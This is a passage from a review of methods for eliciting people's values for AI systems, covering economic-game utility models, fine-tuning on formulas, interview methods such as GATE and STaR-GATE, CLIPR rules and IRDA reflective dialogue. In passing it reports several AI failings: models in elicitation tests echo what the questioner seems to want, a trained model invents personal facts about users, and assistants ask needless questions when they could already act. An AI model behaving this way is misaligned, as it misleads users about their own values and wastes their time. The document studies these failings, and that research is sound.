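In the ultimatum game, a responder might reject €2 out of €10 but accept €3. An offer of €2 leaves the proposer with €8, a gap of €6, so accepting is worth $2 - 6\alpha$ to the responder. Rejecting is worth zero, since both players get nothing. Because she rejects, $2 - 6\alpha$ must be negative, so $\alpha$ is above 0.33. At €3 the gap is €4. She accepts, so $3 - 4\alpha$ can't be negative, and $\alpha$ is at most 0.75. An offer of €2.50 would narrow the range further, because she would accept it only if $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less. Two or three decisions thus give a usable estimate,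 provided she rejected the €2 because of the gap and not, say, to teach the proposer a lesson.

The dictator game should give $\beta$ in the same way, but the model does not fit how many people play. Each euro a dictator gives away costs her a euro and closes the gap by two, so it reduces her guilt by $2\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, this reduction is worth less to her than the euro, so she keeps everything. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, she gives until the shares are equal. The model therefore predicts that dictators give nothing or half, but many people give something in between. Under the model, a gift of €2 must be either a mistake or a sign that the person's $\beta$ is exactly 0.5.

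A curved formula avoids this. Suppose a dictator maximises $\sqrt{x_{\text{self}}} + 0.5\sqrt{x_{\text{other}}}$. The first euro does the recipient much more good than the fifth, and the dictator gives exactly €2 of her €10. The same gift can therefore count as noise under one formula and a settled preference under another, so a researcher has to choose the formula before inferring the dictator's values.

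People are also inconsistent, so researchers rarely work out parameters from single decisions as above. They let higher utility make a choice more likely instead of certain:

$$P(\text{choice}) = \frac{e^{u/\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\lambda}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all available choices. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from preference training, with utilities divided by a noise parameter $\lambda$ in place of scores. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports estimates that Van Leeuwen and Alger made for 112 people in trust games, ultimatum games and sequential prisoner's dilemmas. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that move before choosing. The estimates were 0.16 for envy, 0.24 for guilt and 7.19 for noise. With that much noise, a person picks an option worth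 ten points more than the alternative only 80% of the time.

The guilt parameter only partly matches what people did. In one of these games, a player who has just seen the other cooperate can take 90 points and leave the other with 10, or cooperate so that both get 75. Guilt of 0.24 reduces the value of the 90 points to 90 − 0.24 × 80, or about 71, so the player should prefer 75 each. When cooperation gives only 65 each, the player should take the 90. Cooperation did fall, from 40% in the first case to 31% in the second, but most people defected in both. One set of parameters for 112 people describes an average, and a player with those parameters would apparently have been in the minority when cooperation gave 75 each.

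### Finding a single number with few questions

Most people have limited patience for games, so it helps if each question does a lot of work. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, propose a way to choose the questions when a person has to weigh some people's outcomes against others'. They assume that she combines the outcomes with a power mean, an average with an adjustable exponent $p$. For $n$ payoffs that count equally, it is:

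$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, whoever has least counts for more. Suppose a person prefers that two strangers get 4 each rather than 1 and 9. The unequal pair has the higher ordinary average, 5 against 4. At $p = 1/2$, it scores $((1 + 3)/2)^2 = 4$, the same as the equal pair, so her exponent must be below 1/2. The next question uses two options that tie at a lower exponent, and her answer shows whether her own exponent is above or below that value. If each answer rules out half of the remaining range, ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold.

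Becquey and colleagues work with losses instead of payoffs. Their exponent $p$ starts at 1, where only the total loss matters, and rises towards infinity, where only the worst-off group matters. They measure the distance between two exponents by how much the resulting scores can differ, rather than halving the range of $p$ directly, because moving from 1 to 2 changes far more judgments than moving from 100 to 101. They prove that the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

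They tested the method on four language models (GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4), but not on people. Over 100 runs from each of two starting points, the search needed ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. However, in a scenario about disaster relief, all four models came out as roughly utilitarian when the search began at $p = 1$, and tended to come out as more egalitarian when it began at infinity. A search can therefore stop quickly at a precise number that mostly reflects its first question. The researchers suspect that the models' answers were following what the questioner seemed to want, and suggest mixing in random dilemmas to break the pattern. People may anchor less, or differently, but finding out would require testing them.

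Another limitation of the method is that the person loses nothing by her answers, like a visitor to the Moral Machine, because she divides losses only among other people. Experimenters could make her one of the recipients, but the method assumes that the weights are known. They would have to find out how much weight she gives herself, which would add a second unknown to the search.

### Training a model on a formula

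A formula with a person's values as parameters can generate training data, so nobody has to rate thousands of outputs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tries this with two invented characters. The "rational" one cares only about its own payoff. The "moral" one gives equal weight to its expected payoff against other people and the payoff it would get against a copy of itself, based on Kant's principle that you should act on rules you could want everyone to follow.

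One of the study's games is a sequential prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection 38 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 34. The researchers gave both characters the average expectations of the 112 people, who thought that 28% of opponents would return cooperation and 11% would cooperate even after a defection. The rational character then reasons as follows:

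- Moving first, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates.
- Moving second, after the other player has cooperated, it defects, because 90 is more than 81.

A completely selfish player should thus open with cooperation, so a single cooperative choice is weak evidence of a player's values. The selfish plan looks worse for the moral character. Against a copy of itself, it would earn 34 half the time and 90 the other half, an average of 62, while returning cooperation would earn 81. With both halves of the formula included, returning cooperation scores about 65 and the selfish plan about 57.

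The researchers generated 400 such examples with written reasoning for each character and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. In most examples, altruism or a dislike of inequality would have led to a different answer, so the model had to learn the intended motive. All the examples were prisoner's dilemmas, but the researchers then had each model play 50 rounds of all three kinds of game.

| Share of decisions | People | GPT-4o, untuned | "Rational" model | "Moral" model |
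|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

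Untuned GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, and it still cooperated at a high rate when instructed to be self-interested or moral. Training produced the intended difference in behavior that a short description had not. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained rational model never returned cooperation, while the moral one usually did.

Outside the prisoner's dilemma, the labels "rational" and "moral" fit the models badly. A selfish trustee keeps all the money, but the rational model returned it more than half the time. In the most lopsided ultimatum game, the responder gets 15 points for accepting and 10 for rejecting. The rational model rejected every time, whereas 81% of people accepted. The moral model accepted only 2% of the time, although a Kantian accepts any offer, according to the study. When the researchers fitted the utility formula to the trained models' play, the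 guilt parameter was 0.22 for the rational model and 0.44 for the moral one, even though the formulas used to produce their training data had no guilt term.

The researchers also asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy a self-driving car that saves the most lives even at its passengers' expense. The rational model's rating fell from 87.5 with a co-worker on board to 20 with a family member, while the moral model's stayed at about 66. This difference may not reflect self-interest against principle, because the rational model also gave a car that protects its passengers a rating of 0 with a family member on board, compared with 46 from people, and the moral model's answers were close to those of untuned GPT-4o.

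Neither model is based on an actual person. The only human data in the training are the average beliefs about opponents. The pipeline would work just as well with one real person's levels of envy and guilt in place of the invented values. Its main appeal for personal tuning is that a few dozen of that person's decisions could yield as many training examples as a developer wants. Judging by the ultimatum results, though, the trained model might copy the person in one game but not in another.

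The view that costs reveal values is also odd when applied to language models, because a model can't lose money. GPT-4o's choices stayed the same whether its instructions valued a point at $0.50 or at $5,000.

### Fitting instructions to a crowd

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) search for instructions that make a model play games as people do, without changing its weights. The main danger is that instructions can fit one game but fail in another. In their invented example, people offer between $6 and $9 out of $20 in a dictator game. The instruction "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" fits these offers perfectly but makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide, while "You are self-interested but fair" might fit both games. To avoid this problem, they draw the instructions from a theory of why people choose as they do, fit them to one set of games, and check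 them on games with different rules.

The test of social preferences used experiments by Charness and Rabin, in which a dictator picks one of two ways to divide money. GPT-4o's instructions set its concern with the total payoff, its self-interest and its dislike of inequality, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A search over 20 combinations looked for the three simulated players whose pooled choices best matched those of the human dictators in six games. The table gives the average gap between the share of simulated players and the share of people who chose a given option.

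| Games | GPT-4o without instructions | Three fitted players |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for fitting | 42 points | 20 points |
| Twenty two-stage games, player moving first | 52 points | 17 points |
| Twenty two-stage games, player moving second | 29 points | 15 points |
| Eight new three-player games | 26 points | 21 points |

For the three-player games, Manning and Horton recruited 494 new participants and paid them according to their choices. The improvement in these games is modest, and a gap of 21 points is still large. As a control, Manning and Horton replaced the dials with fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. Players with these dials matched people no better than GPT-4o without instructions, so the content of the dials matters.

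The stakes were real but small. In one of the three-player games, a participant could take $1.00 and leave the others $0.75 each, or take $0.50 and leave them $1.00 each. She made three decisions, and one of them counted only if the experimenters drew her from her group of three. Choosing the generous option therefore cost her 50 cents with a probability of one in nine, or about 6 cents on average, which is far less than a person would give up by turning down a promotion on principle.

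Manning and Horton's larger test concerned strategic reasoning. They generated 883,320 variants of a game in which players request an amount of money and can earn a bonus depending on what the other player requests. In total, 4,249 people played games from a sample of 1,500 variants. With instructions fitted months earlier to a single game, GPT-4o assigned people's actual choices, on average, 1.54 times the probability it assigned without instructions. The ratio was 1.38 relative to Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic prediction, and 1.22 relative to a guess that treated every option as equally likely. On this measure, that guess therefore predicted choices better than both uninstructed GPT-4o and Nash equilibrium.

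All of this fits a population. The three simulated dictators resemble people only as a mixture. None of them stands for a person, and their individual settings would describe a person poorly. One has self-interest and dislike of inequality both at 10, and another has all three concerns at 3 or below.

### A short vector for one person

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to fitting individuals. A type vector is a list of trait levels, such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5, that describes the player a language model should imitate. The five traits are altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, each with five levels, which gives 3,125 possible vectors. The researchers try different vectors, have the model play each game, and keep the vector that brings the model's play closest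 to the human choices.

Their full data set holds 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries, in ten roles from classic games. Most people played too few roles for an individual fit, but 1,734 had played at least five, and the researchers looked for a single vector for each that worked in all of that person's games. Some people needed only one or two traits and others needed more. The best vectors fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. One cluster combined strategic skill with a taste for risk, and another combined fairness with strong caution, but none combined strong caution with strong strategic skill.

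These 1,734 people made 9,269 decisions, a little over five each. With thousands of vectors to choose from, one will probably match a person's five decisions by chance. To guard against this, the researchers left out one game, fitted each person's vector to the others, and had the model play the missing game with that vector. They compared the results with machine-learning models that had seen how other people played the missing game, and report that by this standard the vectors matched almost all subjects well. This held-out test covers individuals and games with different rules, which is more than either of the GPT-4o studies above attempted. It does not test whether behaviour in the games predicts behaviour outside them, such as whether a person who returns money in a trust game also keeps promises to a neighbour.

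It is less clear what the vectors record. The three traits that together came close to matching human play were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Altruism and fairness are not among them, although Jackson and colleagues found that altruism alone fits play well in games where a player's choice affects someone else's payoff. They caution that a good fit does not by itself establish people's motives, and that the traits need not mean what their names suggest. This hardly matters for predicting play, but it matters a good deal for a value record, because a woman who reads that her assistant has recorded her as "trust 2, risk aversion 4" can't tell whether this is why she refused to sell her colleague's number. If the label is wrong, the assistant may misjudge what she wants in situations that aren't games.

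### Models that predict the spread of answers

Decision models are a newer kind of AI model. They take a description of a situation and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in one step, without writing any text. Saxena and colleagues compared ten of them with eight language models. Human data from earlier experiments covered seven roles in five games: the dictator, ultimatum, trust, public-goods and bomb games. The models had no training on these players and no information about any individual. Each model faced each role 50 times, and the researchers compared its answers with the spread of human answers.

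Language models tend to repeat the most typical human answer. The four leading decision models varied their answers more like people do, and came significantly closer to the human distribution in 79 of 80 pairwise comparisons. The language models were better at matching the most common human answer. These comparisons only measure how well a model fits a population. If a decision model assigns a 30% probability to keeping all the money, it predicts that three in ten people will keep it, but not which people.

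The same study used a field experiment by Mas and Pallais in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the leading decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, as the applicants had, while the language models switched abruptly.

Some people choose carelessly even when it means lower pay, which is a problem for the view that a price shows what people care about. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25% to 30% of job applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random, based on how many took the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less. Researchers can estimate this share in a large group and correct for it, but if one person makes five decisions, they can't tell which of them was careless.

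## The view that people can state their values if asked the right questions

When the woman with the mail assistant refuses to sell a colleague's number, an economist can calculate what the refusal cost her but has to guess why she refused, which she could explain if asked. Some AI researchers think people could likewise state most of what they want from a model, but leave it out because it doesn't occur to them to mention it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a model for a pasta recipe and doesn't mention a diet. If that person is a vegetarian, the model can find out by asking, without a simulated dinner or a cash payment.

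On this view, the person has information that the model needs but can't see which parts the model lacks. The woman would be unlikely to write "don't tell my manager about hospital appointments" in a list of instructions, because it seems obvious to her. This is Fischhoff's philosophy of articulated values, except that people may not volunteer the answers they already have. If this view is right, an interviewer only has to choose good questions and doesn't have to help people work out what they value. A language model might do this cheaply for millions of people.

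People seem to be poor at foreseeing what a model needs to know. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), participants described in writing which online articles they like, so that a model could predict their choices. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well their text covered their preferences at 5.3 on average, but at only 3.9 after they had seen the test articles. Another participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and then accepted one ending in .edu. This person may have forgotten about universities, in which case a question would have helped. But they may also have made up the rule on the spot and had no settled view for a question to bring out.

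### Generative active task elicitation

Li and colleagues called their alternative generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model interviews the person and writes each new question in light of the earlier answers. They tried three kinds of question, shown here with examples on whether it is ever right to steal a loaf of bread:

- An edge case for the person to judge, such as stealing from a large company to feed your family when you can't find work.
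- A yes/no question about a general point, such as whether a starving child justifies the theft.
- An open question, such as how hunger and poverty affect the ethics of stealing.

Besides the bread, the interviews covered taste in online articles and the format of valid email addresses. The 388 participants each had up to five minutes. Some answered GPT-4's questions and others wrote their own description. For the articles, two further groups labelled examples from a news collection. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what each person had provided. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so if it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

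The interviews had higher final scores than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and did better in seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly the score rose. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in every domain, though the difference on the bread question could have been due to chance. For articles, open questions did significantly better than labelling. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and usually less so. The gains are modest, but real people supplied both the answers and the judgments, which is rare in this area of research.

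Participants said the questions raised points they hadn't considered, more so in the tasks about bread and email addresses than in the one about articles. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, and for a designer it is. But it fits awkwardly with this view, because someone who first meets a consideration during an interview is at least partly working out an answer rather than only reporting one.

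The researchers also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. On each test question, about the same share of participants said yes whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a description. This rules out a large shift in one direction, but the interviews could still have made some people more lenient and others stricter, since those changes would cancel out in the total.

### Choosing the most informative question

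GATE's instructions simply tell GPT-4 to write the most informative question it can. Information theory offers a way to calculate which question that is. Suppose the assistant has narrowed the woman's rule about her health information to four equally likely possibilities: tell nobody, tell family only, tell family and the people who treat her, or tell anyone who asks. Its uncertainty, or entropy, is

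$$H = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

where $p(h)$ is the probability of possibility $h$. Four equally likely possibilities give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives zero. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H_a$$

Here $P(a \mid q)$ is the chance of hearing answer $a$, and $H_a$ is the entropy that would remain.

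The assistant could ask whether her pharmacist may know about a prescription. Two of the four rules imply yes and two imply no, so either answer leaves two possibilities and 1 bit of entropy. The gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. It could instead ask about her sister. Only the first rule implies no, so there is a one in four chance of a no, which would identify her rule, and a three in four chance of a yes, which would leave three possibilities and $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Asking whether she cares about privacy would provide no information, because she would say yes under any of the four rules.

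The assistant always identifies the rule in two questions if it starts with the pharmacist question, but needs 2.25 on average if it starts with the sister question. This difference grows with the number of possible rules. A question yields less information when answers are unreliable. If the person answering misreads one question in ten, the pharmacist question yields only 0.53 bits.

The calculation works only if the right rule is on the list. The woman's actual rule might be that her sister can know anything except news that would frighten her. Questions that only distinguish between the four listed rules will never reveal this, and the assistant will become confident in a wrong one. Andukuri and colleagues describe a system called OPEN, which uses this kind of calculation to pick questions but can only ask people to compare two options on a fixed set of features. An open question is more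 likely to reveal an unlisted rule, but its information gain is much harder to calculate because the possible answers aren't known in advance.

Li and colleagues used entropy to check that their participants disagreed enough for interviews to be worthwhile. It averaged 0.77 bits per test question, where an even split would give 1. If every question had exactly that entropy, guessing the majority's answer would be right for about 77% of people. Li and colleagues compared GATE with GPT-4's predictions made without any information about the person, but not with this majority guess.

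### Training models to ask

Standard preference training does little to encourage questions, because it rewards a good answer to a single request. Andukuri and colleagues cite evidence that it even makes models less likely to ask follow-up questions. Their method, STaR-GATE, was an early attempt to train the skill directly. It uses three models:

1. GPT-4 reads an invented person's biography and a request, and writes an ideal reply for that person.
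2. A small model, Mistral 7B, sees only the request. It asks up to three questions, and a third model answers them in the role of the person.
3. For each pairing of a person with a request, the researchers run ten such conversations and keep the one that makes GPT-4's ideal reply most probable.
4. They train the small model on the questions in the conversations they kept and on its own final replies, and then repeat the process.

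After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 72% of the time. Training on the questions alone made the model lose its ability to answer, so it kept asking questions. Training it on the ideal replies also failed, because it learned to invent personal facts about the user.

Much of the 72% win rate seems to come from better use of the answers. Andukuri and colleagues also had the original model write replies based on the trained model's conversations. The win rate of these replies over those based on its own conversations peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% in the third round. So the better questions helped only a little when the model writing the reply had not been trained to use the answers.

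The ideal replies are also a strange target, because training toward them rewards finding out facts about a person whether or not they matter for the request. One invented person, Zara, is an astrophysicist who receives mysterious letters from a stranger. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, GPT-4's ideal reply compares unexpected interview questions to the letters. A conversation that uncovers the letters would make this reply more probable and so score well in training, although a real applicant would probably find the remark unsettling.

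Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, trained a model on bad conversations as well as good ones, using direct preference optimization to make it favour the best of each ten over the worst. By their measure, the new model beat the untrained one 83% of the time, and STaR-GATE did so 74% of the time. The users were again simulated, and the judge was again GPT-4, which compared each pair of replies twice, once in each order. STaR-GATE won 82% of the time in one order and 66% in the other. That 16-point difference is larger than the new method's 9-point gain over STaR-GATE. Averaging the two orders removes this bias, but a judge whose choices depend so much on order is a poor guide to which reply a person would want.

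In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a model to ask people about their taste in films without relying on ideal replies. They began with profiles of people's taste, which a language model had written from their real ratings. They removed the facts from each profile one at a time, from the most specific, such as a dislike of animated musicals, to favourite genres. For each fact, a model wrote a question that would recover it. They then trained a second model to produce that question when given only what was left of the profile. The resulting interview reverses the order of removal, starting with genres and moving on to directors and humour.

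In tests, the trained interviewer model had ten questions to reconstruct a profile it had not seen. Training raised one measure of word overlap with the original profile from 0.40 to 0.68. However, the simulated user had been trained on data made in the same way as the interviewer's, so the two had in effect been trained on the same questions. When the researchers replaced this user with Google's larger Gemini model, which lacked that training, it left more questions unanswered and the scores fell.

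### From answers to written rules

These interviewers produce a transcript, which a model has to reinterpret every time it acts. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) have the model write down rules instead. Their system, CLIPR, starts with examples of the tasks ahead, such as fetching a drink from a kitchen with tea, cola and coffee. It looks for differences between the options that the person hasn't yet mentioned, such as temperature or caffeine, and asks about those. It then turns the answers into a numbered list of rules, such as "always serve drinks cold" and "avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch".

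CLIPR then tracks how often the person accepts its decisions, and considers asking again only when that rate drops well below its past average. In most of the tests, an average of 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points would put the threshold at 65%. CLIPR adopts a revised list only if the new rules do at least as well on past decisions as the old ones. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check blocked 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

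In the main tests, a language model played a user with a fixed profile. CLIPR chose that user's preferred option in 83% of kitchen requests, 48% of tidying tasks and 67% of requests to fetch an object. GATE did so in 64%, 34% and 60%. Hyk and Saisubramanian also recruited 30 people aged 18 to 30. With these participants, CLIPR was right 84% of the time and GATE 69.5% on kitchen tasks like those in the examples. On 41 less familiar tasks, however, they were nearly level, at 87% and 85%.

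The first of these gaps amounts to only two of the 14 tasks of the familiar kind. CLIPR could also ask for clarification after it had started making decisions, while GATE had only its opening questions, so the written rules may not account for the whole difference. Hyk and Saisubramanian used a "fixed preference profile" for all the methods, but they don't make clear whether it was the participant's own or one they had assigned. If they assigned it, the participants were playing a role too.

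CLIPR's rules are still a good way to record values. People can check them, and 29 of the 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences. Rules written by one language model often worked when another model used them. However, the method assumes that preferences stay the same while the system is in use.

### When a question isn't worth asking

An informative question can still waste the person's time. Suppose the woman has said that her pharmacist must not be told about the prescription, so the remaining rules are "tell nobody" and "tell family only". Asking whether her sister may be told would yield a full bit of information, because the answer would show which rule she holds. But if the message waiting for a reply is from her manager, both rules forbid the disclosure, so the assistant should write the reply without asking.

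*Ask, Relax, or Act?*, by a different team (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), turned this idea into a benchmark. A model should act if some option is acceptable under every preference consistent with what it knows. If each possible preference has an acceptable option but no option suits them all, it should ask. If nothing satisfies the constraints, as when no flat fits both the budget and the commute, asking more about preferences won't help, so it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. The tasks come in similar-looking pairs, where the model can act in one but must ask or propose a change in the other. Exact algorithms determine the right response, and no people or simulated users take part.

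OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it could already have acted. It erred on about 14% of those tasks, compared with under 1% of the tasks that required it to ask or to propose a change. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet made the same kind of mistake more often. On this evidence, current models are good at noticing when a preference is missing but often fail to recognize when they can act without it.

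The fault may be easy to reduce. In another set of pairs, Astra got both halves right 77% of the time, and 98% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. But these are logic puzzles that list every possible preference in advance. An assistant in real use has to come up with the possibilities itself, and if it misses one, it may act when it should have asked a question.

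### The trouble with simulated users

The tests of STaR-GATE, TO-GATE and the film interviews described above did not use live people to answer the questions, because training takes thousands of conversations and people are slow and expensive. But scores can change a good deal depending on who answers. For STaR-GATE, the table gives the highest share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's. For the other two methods, it gives the share of correct choices on the 14 familiar kitchen tasks.

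| Method | Who answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | Mixtral 8x7B, the model used in training | 72% |
| STaR-GATE | Mistral 7B | 65% |
| STaR-GATE | Gemma 7B | 62% |
| GATE | A language model with a fixed profile, up to 15 questions | 100% |
| GATE | 30 people, up to 5 questions | 69.5% |
| CLIPR | A language model with a fixed profile | 94.6% |
| CLIPR | 30 people, up to 5 opening questions | 84% |

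GATE did better than CLIPR with a simulated user but clearly worse with people. Some of GATE's drop must be due to the smaller number of questions, so the two results aren't fully comparable. Still, they give little reason to trust simulated users, even just to rank methods against each other.

In their original study of GATE, Li and colleagues repeated their experiments with simulated participants. The simulations predicted fairly well which methods would work best with people for recommending articles and validating email addresses, but not for judging when it is acceptable to steal bread, the only one of the three domains about moral values. Each simulated participant in that domain had a short label, such as "follower of Kant", and real people's views about theft probably can't be summed up that way.

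A more basic problem is that a simulated user has the kind of values this view says people have. Its profile is complete and written out before the conversation starts. Hyk and Saisubramanian forbade their simulated users to invent any preference outside the profile, and the simulated film fans were told to say they didn't know when the profile didn't cover a question. A high score therefore shows that a model can recover such a profile by asking, but not that people have one, since the simulated user was given its profile. Simulations remain useful for screening out bad interviewers, because a model that fails with a user who knows all its preferences is unlikely to do better with one who is unsure.

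That leaves two studies in which people answered. Apart from the stolen bread, they covered reading habits, email addresses, drinks and snacks. Most people have chosen thousands of drinks, so even someone who believes that people have only a few basic values would expect them to have ready answers about drinks. Neither study asked about anything as unfamiliar as the insurer's offer for the woman's step count. Even the most informative question about that offer may get an improvised answer unless the interviewer also helps her think it through, as Blair and colleagues try to do with their reflective dialogue system, IRDA.

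## The view that people form their values by reflecting on them

Suppose the insurer offers to cut the woman's premium by €8 a month if her assistant shares her daily step count. She may first think that the count is harmless and the money is useful. A minute later she may realise that a week of very low counts would show the insurer when she was in hospital. Then she may remember that the insurer pays the hospital's bills and already knows. The first answer she gives an interviewer would depend on which of these thoughts came first.

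If Fischhoff's philosophy of basic values is right about this case, a better question wouldn't uncover her answer, because she still has to work it out. The best argument for helping her is that, if Slovic is right about constructed preferences, the wording of the question probably influences what she says even without help. If the interviewer gives her relevant considerations, time to think and a chance to revise, she is more likely to reach an answer she will stand by. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research suggesting that people state more stable preferences after reflecting on trade-offs.

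Chen and Tielman (2023) make a separate argument in *AI Alignment Dialogues* about programs that help people change their habits. Someone who wants to quit smoking still buys cigarettes, so a program that learned this person's values from behaviour would learn the wrong ones. Chen and Tielman propose that the user and the program talk to reach an understanding and keep it up to date. They used focus groups to study how such conversations might affect people.

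This view makes success harder to define. If the woman forms her answer during the conversation, the record can't be judged by whether it matches an answer she already had. Her endorsement isn't enough to show success either, because a good salesman might also leave her with an answer she endorses. One available test is held-out accuracy, which Blair and colleagues used for Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA).

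### How IRDA works

In the first of their two studies, participants watched a blue agent move around a small grid of four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. The blue agent earned a reward for picking apples and none for picking up garbage. Participants had to teach the system when its behaviour was "respectful". Everyone knows the word, but few people have considered what respect requires of a blue square in an orchard. IRDA proceeds as follows:

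1. The system groups recorded runs of the agent into clusters with similar features, and picks the run closest to the centre of each cluster. The person therefore sees a few very different examples.
2. The person says whether each run is respectful, and why.
3. A language model reads these critiques and guesses which features the person is using. It also suggests features the person could consider instead.
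4. The person explains why these features do or don't matter. If their view has changed, they go back to step 2. Blair and colleagues call this the preference construction loop.
5. Once the person's view has settled, the model judges a second pool of runs and asks about the one it is least sure of. It repeats this until its uncertainty falls below a set threshold.

Suppose a participant objects to a run because the blue agent entered a neighbour's orchard. The model might guess that she cares about boundaries, and ask whether she would still object if the agent had gone in to clear away garbage. She may have an answer ready, or she may never have thought about the question.

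The uncertainty in step 5 is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

where $p_1$ is the probability the model gives to the label "respectful" and $p_0$ the probability it gives to "disrespectful". With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $U$ is 0.2. With 0.55 and 0.45 it is 0.9, so the model would ask about that run first. This is much easier to calculate than expected information gain, because it doesn't need a list of every rule the person might hold. However, it only picks up doubts the model already has. If the model is sure that she cares about boundaries when she really cares about garbage, it will confidently mislabel some runs and have no reason to ask about them.

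### Two tests with people

Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people from the University of Waterloo for the orchard study and another nine for a study with driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine. To save time, the researchers allowed only one pass through each loop, so nobody repeated the loops until their view was stable. Each participant then labelled 50 cases, 20 of which were used as the test.

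The researchers compared IRDA, which ran on GPT-3.5, with a version that received examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on participants' labels. Random guessing would score 50% in both studies.

| Method | Examples per person | "Respectful" behaviour, balanced accuracy | Driving dilemmas, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 4 (orchard) or 6 (driving) | 68% | 65% |
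| The same without reflection | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on one person's labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

In the orchard, reflection added nine points (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). The network trained on everyone's labels, 630 in total, did no better than chance. Participants meant quite different things by "respect". Blair and colleagues found 12 features in participants' explanations. One participant considered only whether agents stayed in their own orchards, three others used seven features each, and only one pair used exactly the same set. Some rules depended on order, such as collecting garbage before apples. A person can state such a rule in a sentence, but a network has little chance of learning it from 30 yes/no labels.

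That advantage doesn't depend on anyone forming a value during the conversation. Only seven of the 21 participants entered the preference construction loop, which is meant for people whose view has changed. The interviews afterwards suggest that participants' views changed more than this. Participants tended to start with simple ideas about boundaries. The researchers list seven who broadened their definition after seeing examples that challenged it, and five who revised theirs after the model suggested alternatives.

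The comparison can't show whether reflection improved people's answers or only helped them explain themselves. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and each seems to have had just one conversation. So the version without reflection was probably predicting the judgments of people who had reflected, using a record that left out their reflection. Some participants may also have adopted a criterion the model suggested, which would have made their judgments easier for the model to predict. A control group that labelled the test cases without any dialogue would help separate these explanations.

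In the driving study, reflection added 12 points, but with nine participants the confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 (p = .05). The small network trained on a person's own labels scored 14 points higher than IRDA and probably took less of that person's time. Participants took about 12 minutes to label 50 dilemmas, so 30 labels would take about seven, while the dialogue took over 18. In the orchard, the same calculation gives about eight minutes for the labels and 16 for the dialogue. IRDA thus needs fewer examples but more time. But participants did the labeling after the dialogue, and people might label more slowly or less consistently if they hadn't first worked out what they thought.

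Driving dilemmas suit a network because 26 numbers can describe each one completely. Participants also agreed more, and eight of the nine considered both the number of casualties and the traffic rules. One participant decided several difficult cases by "first instinct" or "vibes". A network can learn from such choices even though they come with no reasons that a reflective dialogue could record. The woman's mail assistant is probably more like the orchard, since 26 numbers would leave out most of what matters about a message from her sister.

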